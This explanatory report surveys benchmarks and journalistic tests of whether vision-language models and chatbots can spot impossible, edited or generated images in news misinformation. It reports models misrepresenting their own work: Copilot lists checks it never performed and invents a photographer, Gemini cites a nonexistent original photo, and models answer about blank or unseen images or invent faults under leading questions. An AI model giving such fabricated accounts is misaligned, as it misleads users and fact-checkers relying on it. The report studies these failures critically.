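The fall from 64.0% to 40.8% suggests that LLaVA relied on shortcuts. For example, one way to give an object a shadow that points in the wrong direction is to move the light that casts it. Another is to render the shadow separately and copy it into the picture, which may leave a faint edge. If all the wrong shadows in training were copied, a model could learn to detect that edge. It would then do well on new scenes with copied shadows but miss wrong shadows without the edge.

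A model that had learned that shadows must agree with the light should detect a wrong shadow regardless of how it was produced. The drop was also twice as large as the one for new objects and lighting, even though the pictures looked more like the training set. Other violations have similar clues. For instance, removing the small dark area where an object touches the floor can leave a bright rim.

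Shortcuts may not have caused the whole drop. Esfahani and colleagues matched the size and strength of the violations across methods, but they tested people only on the first kind of scene. If the new method also made the violations harder for people to recognise, part of the drop would come from that added difficulty. Some of LLaVA's ability also carried over, since always giving the same answer would score only 1.5%.

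Some of LLaVA's errors had more to do with choosing the right label than with understanding the physics. In an earlier trial, it classified every object that wrongly appeared in front of another as a floating object. It also never used the label for a shadow that didn't match the light on the object, usually choosing "wrong shadow direction" instead. The two shadow labels are similar enough that a fact-checker might not care which one a model chose.

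The training was much less useful outside the rendered rooms. LLaVA correctly answered 38.6% of questions about physical faults in pictures from image-editing programs, and 49.1% after it also trained on 20,000 edited pictures. The shortcut result covers only LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023, because Esfahani and colleagues didn't report how the other two models performed on the harder sets.

### One object from the wrong angle

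Some geometric errors become visible only when someone compares two pictures of the same place. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) tests whether models can find them. The researchers started with three views of a realistic, computer-generated room and altered the second view as follows:

1. They chose an object that was visible in all three views.
2. They erased it from the second view and filled the gap with background.
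3. They cut the same object out of the third view and pasted it into the gap.

The pasted object has the right shape and colours, but it is seen from an angle that doesn't match the camera's position. A chair might face slightly the wrong way or seem to tilt off the floor. The model receives the first view, with each object labelled by a letter, and the altered second view. It has to name the object that doesn't fit.

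On 615 such pairs, people were right 84.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for guessing. The best individual model was GPT-5 at 34.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 29.4% and the open model Qwen3-VL 8B at 27.6%. GPT-4o reached 19.0%.

Cutting and pasting can leave traces, so the researchers checked whether the models were detecting those traces. In one control, they erased the object and pasted the same view of it back, which could leave traces but introduced no geometric error. In another, they left the second view unchanged. In both controls, an answer counted as correct if it named the object that was replaced in the real test.

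| Model | Wrong angle | Pasted back unchanged | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34.2% | 15.1% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.4% | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 27.6% | 21.3% | 22.0% |

The traces made almost no difference. But the models named the chosen object more often than chance even when nothing was wrong with it, probably because the procedure tends to choose the kind of object they would guess. The results are therefore worse than they appear, since the geometric error itself added about 19 points for GPT-5 and only 6 for Qwen3-VL.

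The models responded to traces of editing when those traces were large enough. GPT-5's score rose to 48.0% when the researchers greatly enlarged the repaired area around the object. These models found a badly repaired background more easily than an object at an impossible angle.

The models' success also depended on details that hardly affected people. For example, GPT-5 found 45.4% of the errors in distant objects but 27.3% of those in close ones, while people found 84% and 83%. Different models often failed on the same pairs but seldom chose the same wrong object, so combining all the models raised accuracy only to 35.0%.

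This test isolates an ability that a plausibility check needs. Only the geometry of these rooms is strange, so a model can't succeed by relying on which objects usually appear together, as it might with a penguin in a desert. It isn't a direct test of such a check, though, because most misleading posts contain a single picture.

### Newer models

None of these tests includes a model released in late 2026. ContraSense came out in November 2026, but the strongest model in it is GPT-4.1. The rendered-scene benchmark, from October 2026, used models with seven or eight billion parameters, small by current standards. The newest large commercial model in either AnomReason or the two-view test is GPT-5, from August 2025.

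The gaps between models and people come from tests of older models, and current models would probably do better. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o by 8 points on ContraSense, and GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 15 points on the test with two views.

Letting a model reason for longer may not be enough. On the test with two views, GPT-5 scored 34.2% at its low reasoning setting, 31.4% at medium and 30.2% at high. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at about 29% at every setting. If a model has misread the angle of a chair, reasoning for longer may not correct the mistake.

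## False alarms, expectations and believable falsehoods

A model that detects most impossible scenes may still be unreliable on other pictures. It may report faults in ordinary photographs when someone suggests there are some, or describe what a scene normally looks like instead of what the picture shows. Even when it correctly classifies a scene as possible, the claim made with the picture can be false.

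### The effect of a leading question

Someone who suspects a picture will naturally ask a model what is wrong with it. In *LADBench*, Kondapalli, Radovanovic and colleagues (2026) tested how much that question changes the model's answer. They generated just over 1,000 images of homes, cities, workplaces and nature, each with a deliberate fault, such as a mailbox in the middle of a road, a toddler feeding an alligator or a dolphin with gills.

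Seven models first received each image with no text. If a model's response didn't mention the fault, the model received the image again with the words "There is something wrong with this image. Can you detect it?" If it failed again, a third prompt gave a hint about the kind of scene. Another model judged whether each response named the right fault, and people checked about a tenth of the responses.

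The researchers also tested the models on 100 ordinary photographs from one phone, using three similar prompts. For these photographs, the third prompt only suggested there might be an anomaly and asked the model to look closely. The table gives cumulative hit rates for the first two prompts, calculated from the published results, and false-alarm rates for all three.

| Model | Hits, no question | Hits after "something wrong" | False alarms, no question | False alarms, "something wrong" | False alarms, "look closely" |
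|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 78% | 1% | 70% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 35% | 77% | 1% | 85% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 73% | 0% | 90% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54% | 69% | 3% | 80% | 56% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 29% | 64% | 0% | 54% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 27% | 44% | 0% | 98% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 4% | 21% | 7% | 66% | 36% |

GPT-5 named the fault in 44.8% of the images when it was shown them without a question. This figure understates how many faults the model can find, because it had no instruction to look for them and a plain description counted as a failure. After the leading question, GPT-5 found about half of the faults it had not mentioned, which brought its total to 73%.

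The leading question also made GPT-5 find faults that weren't there. It judged all 100 ordinary photographs correctly without a question, but only 10 when told that something was wrong. *LADBench*'s overall score gives two-thirds credit for a fault found after the leading question and subtracts nothing for false alarms, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes first with a score of 70% even though it wrongly faulted 70% of the ordinary photographs after that question.

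Models can also accept a false premise about a blank image. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) asked nine open models questions about blank images. In 28% of cases, the model registered the blank image, which affected its processing, but still invented an answer. Most of these answers gave no sign that the image was blank. The Qwen3-VL models refused to answer in 93–98% of cases, so developers can largely prevent this. But Qwen3-VL 8B wrongly found fault with nearly every ordinary photograph in *LADBench* after the leading question, so a model that handles blank images well can still be highly suggestible.

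A plausibility check should use a neutral question, such as whether the scene could exist. The closest prompt in *LADBench* is "look closely", and GPT-5 had only one false alarm with it. However, *LADBench* didn't use that prompt on the faulty images, so it's unclear how many real faults GPT-5 would have found with it.

### From hit rate to precision

Precision, the share of flagged images that deserved the flag, also depends on how common impossible images are. If p is the share of images that are impossible, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

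precision = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 images (5%) are impossible. With GPT-5's rates after the leading question, h = 73% and f = 90%, the check flags about 37 of these 50 and 855 of the other 950. Its precision is 37/892, or about 4%, compared with 5% for choosing images at random.

This comparison is slightly biased against GPT-5, because a hit required it to name the right fault, while any invented fault in an ordinary photograph counted as a false alarm. But even if it had flagged all 50 impossible images, its precision would have been only 5.5%.

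If GPT-5 were given no question, it would find about 22 of the 50 impossible images. It raised no false alarms on 100 photographs, which would make its precision 100%, but that sample is too small to establish that the true false-alarm rate is zero. If the true rate were 3%, a sample of 100 would still contain no false alarms about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, GPT-5 would wrongly flag 28 or 29 of the 950 other images, and its precision would be 44%.

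The rate on news photographs could be even higher, because many of the phone pictures were landscapes and other natural scenes, which contain less for a model to misread than a crowd or a bombed street.

The 5% is also only an assumption. Surveys of misinformation such as *AMMEBA* don't count impossible scenes separately, and 5% is probably too high for a news feed.

### When expectation replaces sight

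A model has to recognize what a picture shows before it can judge whether the scene is possible. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models report what is usual instead of what is there. It used 300 pairs of generated pictures, each with a strange version and an ordinary one that differ in a single detail, such as a hand with six fingers or five, or a whale in a fish tank or the ocean.

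The models received one picture at a time. Each multiple-choice question about a strange picture offered the correct answer, the answer that would usually be right and two other wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy, strange pictures | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Share of errors on strange pictures that gave the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 89% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74% | 96% | 82% |
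| Kimi K2.5 | 65% | 94% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 95% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 53% | 94% | 79% |
| Average of all eight models | 67% | 93% | 75% |

For every model, at least 58% of errors were the usual answer. That share would have been a third if the models had chosen among the three wrong answers at random.

The models did better on yes-or-no questions, averaging 75% on the strange pictures, but these scores are harder to interpret. For example, one question is whether a mouth has 2 rows of teeth and not 3. The correct answer is "yes" for the ordinary picture and "no" for the strange one, so a model that tends to answer "yes" would do worse on the strange picture even if it identified the number of rows correctly.

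In one small model, Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking, an expectation distorted even a careful count. Asked about a picture with a six-fingered hand, the model counted by naming the fingers (thumb, index, middle, ring, pinky), a method that can never find a sixth.

Models also tend to report missing parts as present. In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), nine deployed models answered correctly for 40–70% of images edited to remove an essential part, compared with 98% for people. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that when models were wrong about edited images, they often gave the expected answer, especially to questions about counting and fashion.

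Lin and colleagues found similar results with ContraSense. When the correct answer itself defied expectation, GPT-4.1 chose it from five options only 45% of the time. It identified the strangest feature of a picture in 72% of cases but the colour of an object in only 35%. Expectation probably doesn't explain every error, because the models also tended to avoid the last option regardless of its content.

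### Rare scenes and longer reasoning

Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, object to using impossible pictures for this kind of test because such pictures test both reading a picture and reasoning about the impossible. They also found that expectations often differ between models, and that models could answer more than 15% of the questions in existing tests without any image.

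They therefore wrote 4,500 questions about rare but real scenes, using photographs where they could find enough and generated images otherwise. Each model answered first without the image, which revealed its expectation, and then with it. The researchers left out questions that the model had answered correctly without the image.

GPT-5.5 was right in 70% of the remaining cases and kept its original answer in 26%, so about 87% of its errors repeated that answer. In one example, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. When asked what the boy wrote, most of the models answered 114.

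The rare scenes matter for misinformation because a model that misreads a real photograph of a bizarre event could also contradict an accurate caption.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. When Ma and colleagues prompted Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step, its accuracy fell from 51% to 43%. But Chen and colleagues found that versions of Qwen3-VL trained specially to reason did better on strange pictures than the ordinary versions at every size tested (58% versus 51% for the largest). Perhaps the training taught the models to check their initial answers, while the prompt alone led Qwen3-VL-8B to justify its initial answers.

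### What happens inside the model

When a model gives the usual answer, it may have failed to detect the odd detail or detected it and disregarded it. In *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, Ling, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that disregarding the detail is more common. They generated eight answers to each *CDH-Bench* question. For a picture of a chair floating in mid-air, about seven in eight answers put the chair on the floor, and one of these described it as "resting on its legs" on the rug. The rest correctly noted that the legs touched nothing.

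Across three models, the chance of at least one correct answer was 15 to 22 percentage points higher with eight attempts than with one. This is weak evidence that the models had seen the detail, because blind guessing among four options would produce at least one correct answer in eight attempts about 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90).

The researchers' training experiment is more convincing. They retrained the language part of Qwen3-VL-8B on text alone and left the visual encoder unchanged. Multiple-choice accuracy on strange pictures rose from 55% to 67%, so the encoder must already have been supplying useful information that the language part wasn't using. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 94%, which suggests that the model hadn't just learned to choose strange answers.

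Sometimes the picture overrides the model's knowledge instead. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave models pictures from WHOOPS! with unfinished sentences. Without a picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a 78% probability as the next word after "The wolf is howling at the". With a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" reached 26%. The model favoured the usual word over the one that fitted the picture in only 27% of 436 examples.

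The researchers traced this competition to a small number of attention heads, parts of a model that control how much each piece of the input affects the next word. They chose 20 heads that favoured the picture and 20 that favoured the usual word. They could raise the share of usual words to 74% or lower it to 16% by strengthening one group and weakening the other. The heads that favoured the picture often focused on its strange part, such as the rainbow colours of a bearskin hat.

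Whether a model answers from the picture or from its expectations seems to depend partly on the question. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. It analyses cases in which a model gives the visible colour when asked about "this" strawberry and the normal colour when asked what colour a strawberry usually is. The model has access to both answers in these cases. A plausibility check needs both at once, because a scene is suspicious only when the picture conflicts with what is normal.

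### Impossible scenes and false claims

Even a model with perfect sight and knowledge would be judging whether a scene is plausible, but a fact-checker usually wants to know whether a post is misleading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 posts are misleading. Five of those show impossible scenes, and so do ten honest posts, which are jokes or art with accurate labels. A perfect plausibility check would flag all 15. As a test for misleading posts, it would have a hit rate of 5% (5 of 100) and a precision of 33% (5 of 15).

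A check that flags anything unusual would also flag authentic photographs. *CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) contains 361 real photographs and screenshots collected from Reddit, 309 of which show something odd, such as an object in the wrong place or a sign with a contradictory message. These pictures record things that really happened, so correctly spotting the oddity would not expose any deception.

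The models they tested also reported oddities that weren't there. GPT-4o, for example, claimed that a chair was missing from a scene where every place was filled. Even so, it had the best F1 for finding oddities, at 57%. The models did better at explaining why something was odd once the researchers told them what the oddity was, scoring between 81% and 91%.

*CAVE* also has models explain how each odd scene could have happened. A plausibility check could include the same step to look for an innocent explanation before flagging a picture.

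### Believable documents

A false picture can also be entirely plausible. For *SYNCRED-BENCH*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT Image 2 to make 600 documents and screenshots, including official notices, receipts, news pages and exam results, that contain false claims. Some were made to look like scans, faxes or photographs of a screen. None depends on an impossible scene, so even a perfect plausibility check should accept them.

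The researchers asked 15 vision-language models whether these images and 450 real ones of similar kinds were AI-generated. They also tested six specialised detectors, and they tested human volunteers on a sample of 200 images. In the table, a hit is a generated image that the system or person recognised as generated.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hive, a commercial detector | 75.2% | 0.9% |
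| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% |
| People, majority of five | 63.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 86.3% | 79.6% |

Llama had the highest hit rate, but only because it classified most images as generated. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted nearly everything.

The models often treated a believable appearance as proof of authenticity. When they accepted a fake, 66% of their explanations cited its structured layout and 61% cited features typical of an app or screenshot. One model accepted a notice postponing an exam because its typography, layout and paper texture looked like those of a real printed notice. Such explanations don't necessarily reveal how a model reached its decision, but they could easily mislead a user.

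Signs of copying also made some fakes more convincing. Commercial models' detection rate was about 11 percentage points lower for fakes that looked like photographs of a screen than for clean digital fakes. Blur and glare would normally be suspicious, but they are expected in a photograph of a screen. The fax style instead raised detection by about 9 points.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these scores measure how well models recognise generated images, not false claims. All their fakes came from one generator, so a detector might score differently on images from another. Checking the exam board's own announcements would do more to establish whether the exam notice is true than any judgement about the paper.

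### Designed oddities and better generators

The impossible scenes in these tests are also unlike most misleading pictures in circulation. The test designers wanted clear answers, so they chose oddities that are easy to see. Chen and colleagues required each oddity to be "visually central", and Kondapalli and colleagues wanted faults obvious to people. Lin and colleagues removed pictures in which the relevant object was too small.

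Someone who wants to deceive, unlike the makers of these test images, tries to show a scene that looks possible. The whiteboard picture of Netanyahu, the supposed explosion at the Pentagon and the father in his wife's clothes all show possible scenes. Anything impossible in such a picture is more likely to be a small accident, such as a badly drawn hand in the background. A model's score on purple lions and burning ice is weak evidence that it would detect that hand. The picture of American troops shooting "reptilians" is closer to the test images, but most viewers could see without a model that the scene is impossible.

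Accidental faults will probably become rarer as image generators improve. Generators already tend to draw what is normal, and researchers who want impossible scenes have to work against this tendency. Chen and colleagues wrote prompts that specified exact numbers and listed each body part separately. For *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025), Luo, Cao and colleagues sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to get one picture that matched an unusual description.

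The same tendency helps someone who wants to make a believable picture of an ordinary event. Text used to be a common weakness of generated images, but GPT Image 2 can produce a readable notice with a coherent layout.

As impossible details become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the images a plausibility check flags, because it still misjudges about as many ordinary photographs. With GPT-5's unprompted hit rate of 44.8% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, precision would fall from 44% to 13% if the share of impossible images fell from 5% to 1%, even though the model was no worse.

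Some faults may last longer than others. Generators still make mistakes in reflections and perspective, which geometric tests can measure even when a picture looks normal. Better vision-language models may also find small faults that current ones miss. But no plausibility check can detect a flawless generated picture of an event that could have happened but didn't.

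## What happens when people use these checks on news images

Outside research, people mostly check a picture by asking a chatbot about it. The answer may be based on a web search, a comparison of the picture with the post, or how the picture looks, and the user often can't tell which. Journalists and fact-checkers who tested such answers found many errors, even for photographs that a reverse image search could have identified.

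### Ten press photographs

In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested seven models (OpenAI's o4-mini-high and GPT-5, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot) on ten photographs of news events by photojournalists from major agencies. The researchers asked whether each photograph was real and what its location, date and source were. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), 14 of 280 queries (5%) produced the right location, date and photographer.

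GPT-5 did best, answering just over a quarter of its queries correctly. If each model received 40 of the queries, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 correct answers, and the other six models together gave about three.

The standard was strict, since knowing the right place and date is often sufficient to expose a false caption. The models were better at identifying locations than dates, and worst at naming photographers. But the photographs had all appeared in the press, so a fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly by following links from a reverse image search.

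Most of the models described the picture in words and searched for those words instead of the picture itself. The same description can fit many pictures. For example, o4-mini-high mistook a house in Morocco, damaged by the 2023 earthquake, for one in Ukraine, because "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes photographs of both.

Visual clues can also mislead. Perplexity identified the 2024 Valencia floods in a photograph from a number plate, the buildings and the muddy water, and then found the photographer. This was the only one of the ten photographs that Perplexity got right. Grok picked up many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a "Venice Beach" shirt and placed the flood in Venice, Italy.

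Every model also classified at least one real photograph as AI-generated, and o4-mini-high misclassified six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza partly because its search hadn't found the picture at a news agency. Some verdicts changed when the researchers submitted a screenshot of a photograph instead of a downloaded copy.

All ten photographs were authentic, so the test measured false alarms but not how many fakes the models would catch. Ten photographs are also too few to rank the models reliably, though GPT-5's lead was large.

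### Invented reasons

Some answers described checks that never took place. For a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, Copilot's answer listed camera metadata, three image search engines and a tool for analysing shadows as its checks. It concluded that "John Smith" had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The uploaded file was a screenshot with no camera metadata.

A false explanation from a checking tool is harder to notice when the tool's verdict is right. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, describes a test with a generated picture of Donald Trump and Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, on a golf course with a McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly classified the picture as generated or edited, but added that the original photograph, without the mascot, dated from March 2024. Novak found no sign of such a photograph, and the link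 Gemini supplied led to a picture of the two men shaking hands. Someone who trusted the explanation would still believe the two men had met on the golf course.

Wang and colleagues measured how often newer models give a correct verdict with enough evidence to support it. In their October 2026 test, GPT-5.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 75.9% from the image alone, but it gave a correct, supported verdict for only 3.7% of the images. With search tools, its balanced accuracy rose to 78.1% and its share of correct, supported verdicts rose to 50.5%. Claude Opus 4.8, which they tested only without tools, reached a balanced accuracy of 72.2% and gave correct, supported verdicts for 6.8% of the images.

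Search tools didn't improve every model's verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly flagged 71% of the legitimate images without search and 70% with it. Companies have released stronger models since, so the best current products may make fewer of these errors.

### When the chatbot supplies the false context

On X, anyone can tag Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of about 1.56 million English-language posts from February to September 2025 that asked Grok or Perplexity to check a claim. In several answers during that period, Grok wrongly identified current photographs from Gaza as old pictures from other countries.

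One of these photographs, by Omar al-Qattaa of the news agency AFP, showed Mariam Dawwas, a severely underweight nine-year-old, in Gaza City on 2 August 2025. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) reports that Grok said it showed Amal Hussain, a Yemeni girl, in October 2018. Users shared that answer widely, and some accused Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament who had posted the photograph, of spreading disinformation. Grok eventually corrected the answer but repeated the error the next day. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral AI, also placed the photograph in Yemen.

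Grok made similar mistakes with other pictures. Atkinson (2025), in *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot*, describes photographs of a malnourished child in Gaza that Grok wrongly placed in Yemen in 2016. Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, investigated a picture of a girl pleading for food, which Abdel Kareem Hana had taken for the Associated Press (AP) in July 2025. Grok identified her as a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq in August 2014. The precise dates in its replies made them look well researched, but one reply gave 11 August and another, quoted in EBU Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*, gave 10 August.

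These were false alarms, because the photographs were authentic and their captions were accurate. They did more damage than a simple "this may be false" would have, because Grok wrongly tied each photograph to a specific person, place or date, which users could then post as a debunking.

The cause is uncertain. Adam Berry, an AI expert whom Dirga consulted, suspected that Grok made the error partly because it was instructed to treat viewpoints from the media as biased. A simpler explanation may be that Grok confused two girls who look somewhat alike. Reuters photographers did photograph Yazidi girls in 2014, and one of them vaguely resembles the girl in Gaza, but Dirga's team found no matching photograph.

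Cases like these can't give an error rate, because journalists write about the failures. The closest measure in *Fact-check?* compares Grok-3 with three professional fact-checkers on 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Grok-3's rate is close to theirs, but both are low, which mainly suggests that many of the posts were hard to rate. The comparison is weak evidence of how well Grok-3 handles questions with a definite answer, such as when a photograph was taken.

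### Generated pictures accepted as real

Chatbots also mistake fake images for real ones. In 2025 a picture appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. His whereabouts were unknown, and people trying to find him asked Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-style search tool, whether the picture was real. The tool wrongly answered that it was.

Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025), in *AI's blind spot*, report that AFP traced the picture, which had more than a million views, to a web developer who had made it "for fun" with Google's own image generator. They also describe a generated picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir that both Gemini and Copilot accepted as real, although it too came from Gemini. Both pictures show plausible scenes, so judging whether the scene was possible wouldn't have exposed them as fabrications.

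A chatbot may not recognise output from its own company's generator. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found that ChatGPT failed to recognise 92.5% of videos from OpenAI's video generator Sora when they lacked the visible watermark.

A hidden watermark can help only if the chatbot reports the detector's result correctly. In July 2026, *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) found that when users uploaded a second file in a conversation, Gemini repeated the watermark result for the first. A real photograph could therefore be given the result for a generated image, or the reverse. Google fixed the fault that month.

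### Full Fact's test and the companies' objections

In February 2026, reporters at the British charity Full Fact began asking Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models a neutral question about many of the claims they were checking. They asked just before publishing each fact check and again afterwards. In August, Full Fact published the results of the first five months, listing 39 major errors, 33 from before the fact checks were published and six from after.

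About 27 of those 33 concern pictures or video. In 14, at least one model accepted edited or generated material as real. In another 11, a model misidentified real footage, for example by placing a Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv. The remaining two involve scenes from a video game and a television series. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the list can't be used to calculate an error rate.

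Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly classified the video of the 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. The video had circulated as footage of a strike on Israel. A user who believed the model would rightly reject the claim about Israel but conclude that a real fire had never happened. The model repeated the error after Full Fact had published the correct explanation.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used an API, a connection meant for software developers, instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product. It also objected that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the image or video files. Google also objected to the developer access and said that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models.

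An API and a consumer product can differ greatly, especially if only one can search the web. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on text questions about recent news. They were right 89–97% of the time with web search and 51–61% without it. But some of the answers Full Fact collected cited Full Fact's own articles, so at least those models had access to the web.

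The strongest objection is that a model given a link never receives the picture if it can't open the post. That may be why ChatGPT identified a generated image of a political rally in Wigan as "the East Lancs car boot sale". Such an answer is almost no evidence of how well ChatGPT reads images, but it suggests that the model will answer when it should report that it can't see the picture. This matters because many people ask about a post by sharing its link.

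Google was partly right about the age of the models. Two of the three were from an older generation, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was from the newest available at the time and also made several errors. Google also said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims in its own retest, but it ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the fact checks were probably already online. Finding a published fact check is much easier than judging a new falsehood, and Full Fact saw several answers improve after publication.

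Because of these objections, the 39 errors can't be used to rank today's products or to measure how well they read images. Tests without these weaknesses still support the broader finding that chatbots often give false answers about news pictures. The Tow Center gave the models it tested image files. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) tested an ordinary consumer product, Google Lens, with stills from misleading videos. For at least ten clips, the AI summaries above the search results either missed that the footage was inauthentic or made other false claims.

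Four of those summaries repeated the claim that had circulated with the clip. One said that a crowd on a beach, apparently in Goa, was at Dover. Google reproduced some of the errors and attributed them to search results in which a matching picture appeared next to a false claim. A system that relies on the text accompanying the closest match will make this mistake even if it analyzes the picture itself accurately.

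Consumer products still had problems after Full Fact's analysis. In autumn 2026, Novak asked several chatbots about a generated picture of Elon Musk balancing silverware on his finger at a White House state dinner. Grok described it as authentic, and Copilot responded that there wasn't enough evidence to decide.

Chatbots seem to do better with false stories in text. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, although AI summaries above search results did worse. The picture tests therefore don't show that chatbots are useless for checking news in general.

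### Whether explanations improve people's judgement

Even a correct verdict helps only if people take it in. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* reports an experiment on this in the United States, India and Singapore. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups:

- A control group, which read unrelated news.
- A group that received links to sources.
- A group that read a written explanation.
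- A group that discussed the claims with a chatbot.

Each false claim paired a real photograph with a false caption. One paired a photograph of a 2020 Amish parade in Ohio with the claim that more than 200,000 Amish people had registered to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1, an open language model, and followed a script based on SNIFFER's two checks. It asked about the picture, the caption, the source and the evidence before giving a verdict. The researchers already knew each photograph's original caption, so they were testing the effect of an explanation rather than the chatbot's ability to find the truth.

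The paper's stated sample of about 2,200 covers only its main comparison, between the chatbot and control groups. All four groups together had more than 4,000 people. Participants rated how true and how fake each claim seemed, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more accurate judgements. The last column shows how each group's score changed over the following week compared with the control group's.

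| Group | Accuracy of judgement | Willingness to share false claims | Change after one week, relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.21 | 2.70 | – |
| Links | 3.22 | 2.54 | +0.02 |
| Written explanation | 3.23 | 2.56 | −0.01 |
| Chatbot | 3.27 | 2.54 | −0.10 |

Only the chatbot improved people's judgement by a statistically significant amount, and the gain was very small (d = 0.097). Every group scored close to 3, the middle of the scale. All three kinds of help made people less willing to share false claims, and plain links worked about as well as talking to the chatbot.

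Some of the conversations suggest why the gain was so small. When the chatbot pointed out that the Amish parade had taken place in Ohio, one participant replied that many Amish people live there, which "makes the March more truthful."

About 2,100 people returned a week later and judged claims without help. No group had kept an advantage. The chatbot group's score fell by 0.10 compared with the control group's, but not by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.09). The decline was significant in some analyses of individual countries, particularly India, but the researchers ran many such comparisons, so a few could look significant by chance. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that one conversation teaches a lasting skill, but only weak evidence that it makes people worse at judging claims.

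A smaller study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern. It followed 67 people for a month as they judged real and AI-generated pairs of headlines and images. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21% while they had a chatbot's help. But their accuracy on new items without help was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. Fatigue might explain some of that decline.

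The gain is also larger than users should expect in practice, because the researchers removed the six items, out of 55, that the system had misclassified. The chatbots' advice may have been too general. One participant told MIT News that the chatbots recommended checking several sources but taught little about exploring an image's context.

### How professionals do it

Asking whether a picture is "real" combines two questions that fact-checkers treat separately. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses "authentication" for establishing that a photograph is genuine and "verification" for establishing the facts about what it shows. Its example is a photograph of a missile fragment outside a school in Israel. The photograph could be genuine and the fragment might still not come from an Iranian missile, so reporters at *The New York Times* consulted weapons experts.

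Checking a news image usually starts with a reverse image search. Lusa (2025), a Portuguese news agency, describes how such a search led from a disputed photograph of Yazan, a two-year-old in Gaza, to al-Qattaa's original report for AFP from a refugee camp. For the picture of the girl pleading for food, Dirga's team found other pictures of her in a dated sequence that Hana had taken on the same day. A sequence is much stronger evidence than a single captioned copy, because someone who wanted to fake the date would have to explain all the other frames.

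The date an image first appeared online can also rule out a claim about what it shows. Some users said a picture of a crowd showed a march in London on 16 May 2026, while others linked it to a Shakira concert in Brazil on 2 May. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* reports that the picture had been online since at least February, which excludes both events. A watermark from Google's AI tools was separate evidence that someone had generated or edited it.

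If no earlier copy exists, fact-checkers look for clues to the location, such as signs, plants, buildings and languages. They may also contact people who were there. AFP's journalists spoke to Mariam Dawwas's mother, and they found the maker of the Elizaldy Co picture, who told them how he had created it. They could not have learned this from the picture alone. But Schellmann and colleagues warn that these contacts need checking too, since AI can now imitate an organisation's website or a witness on a call.

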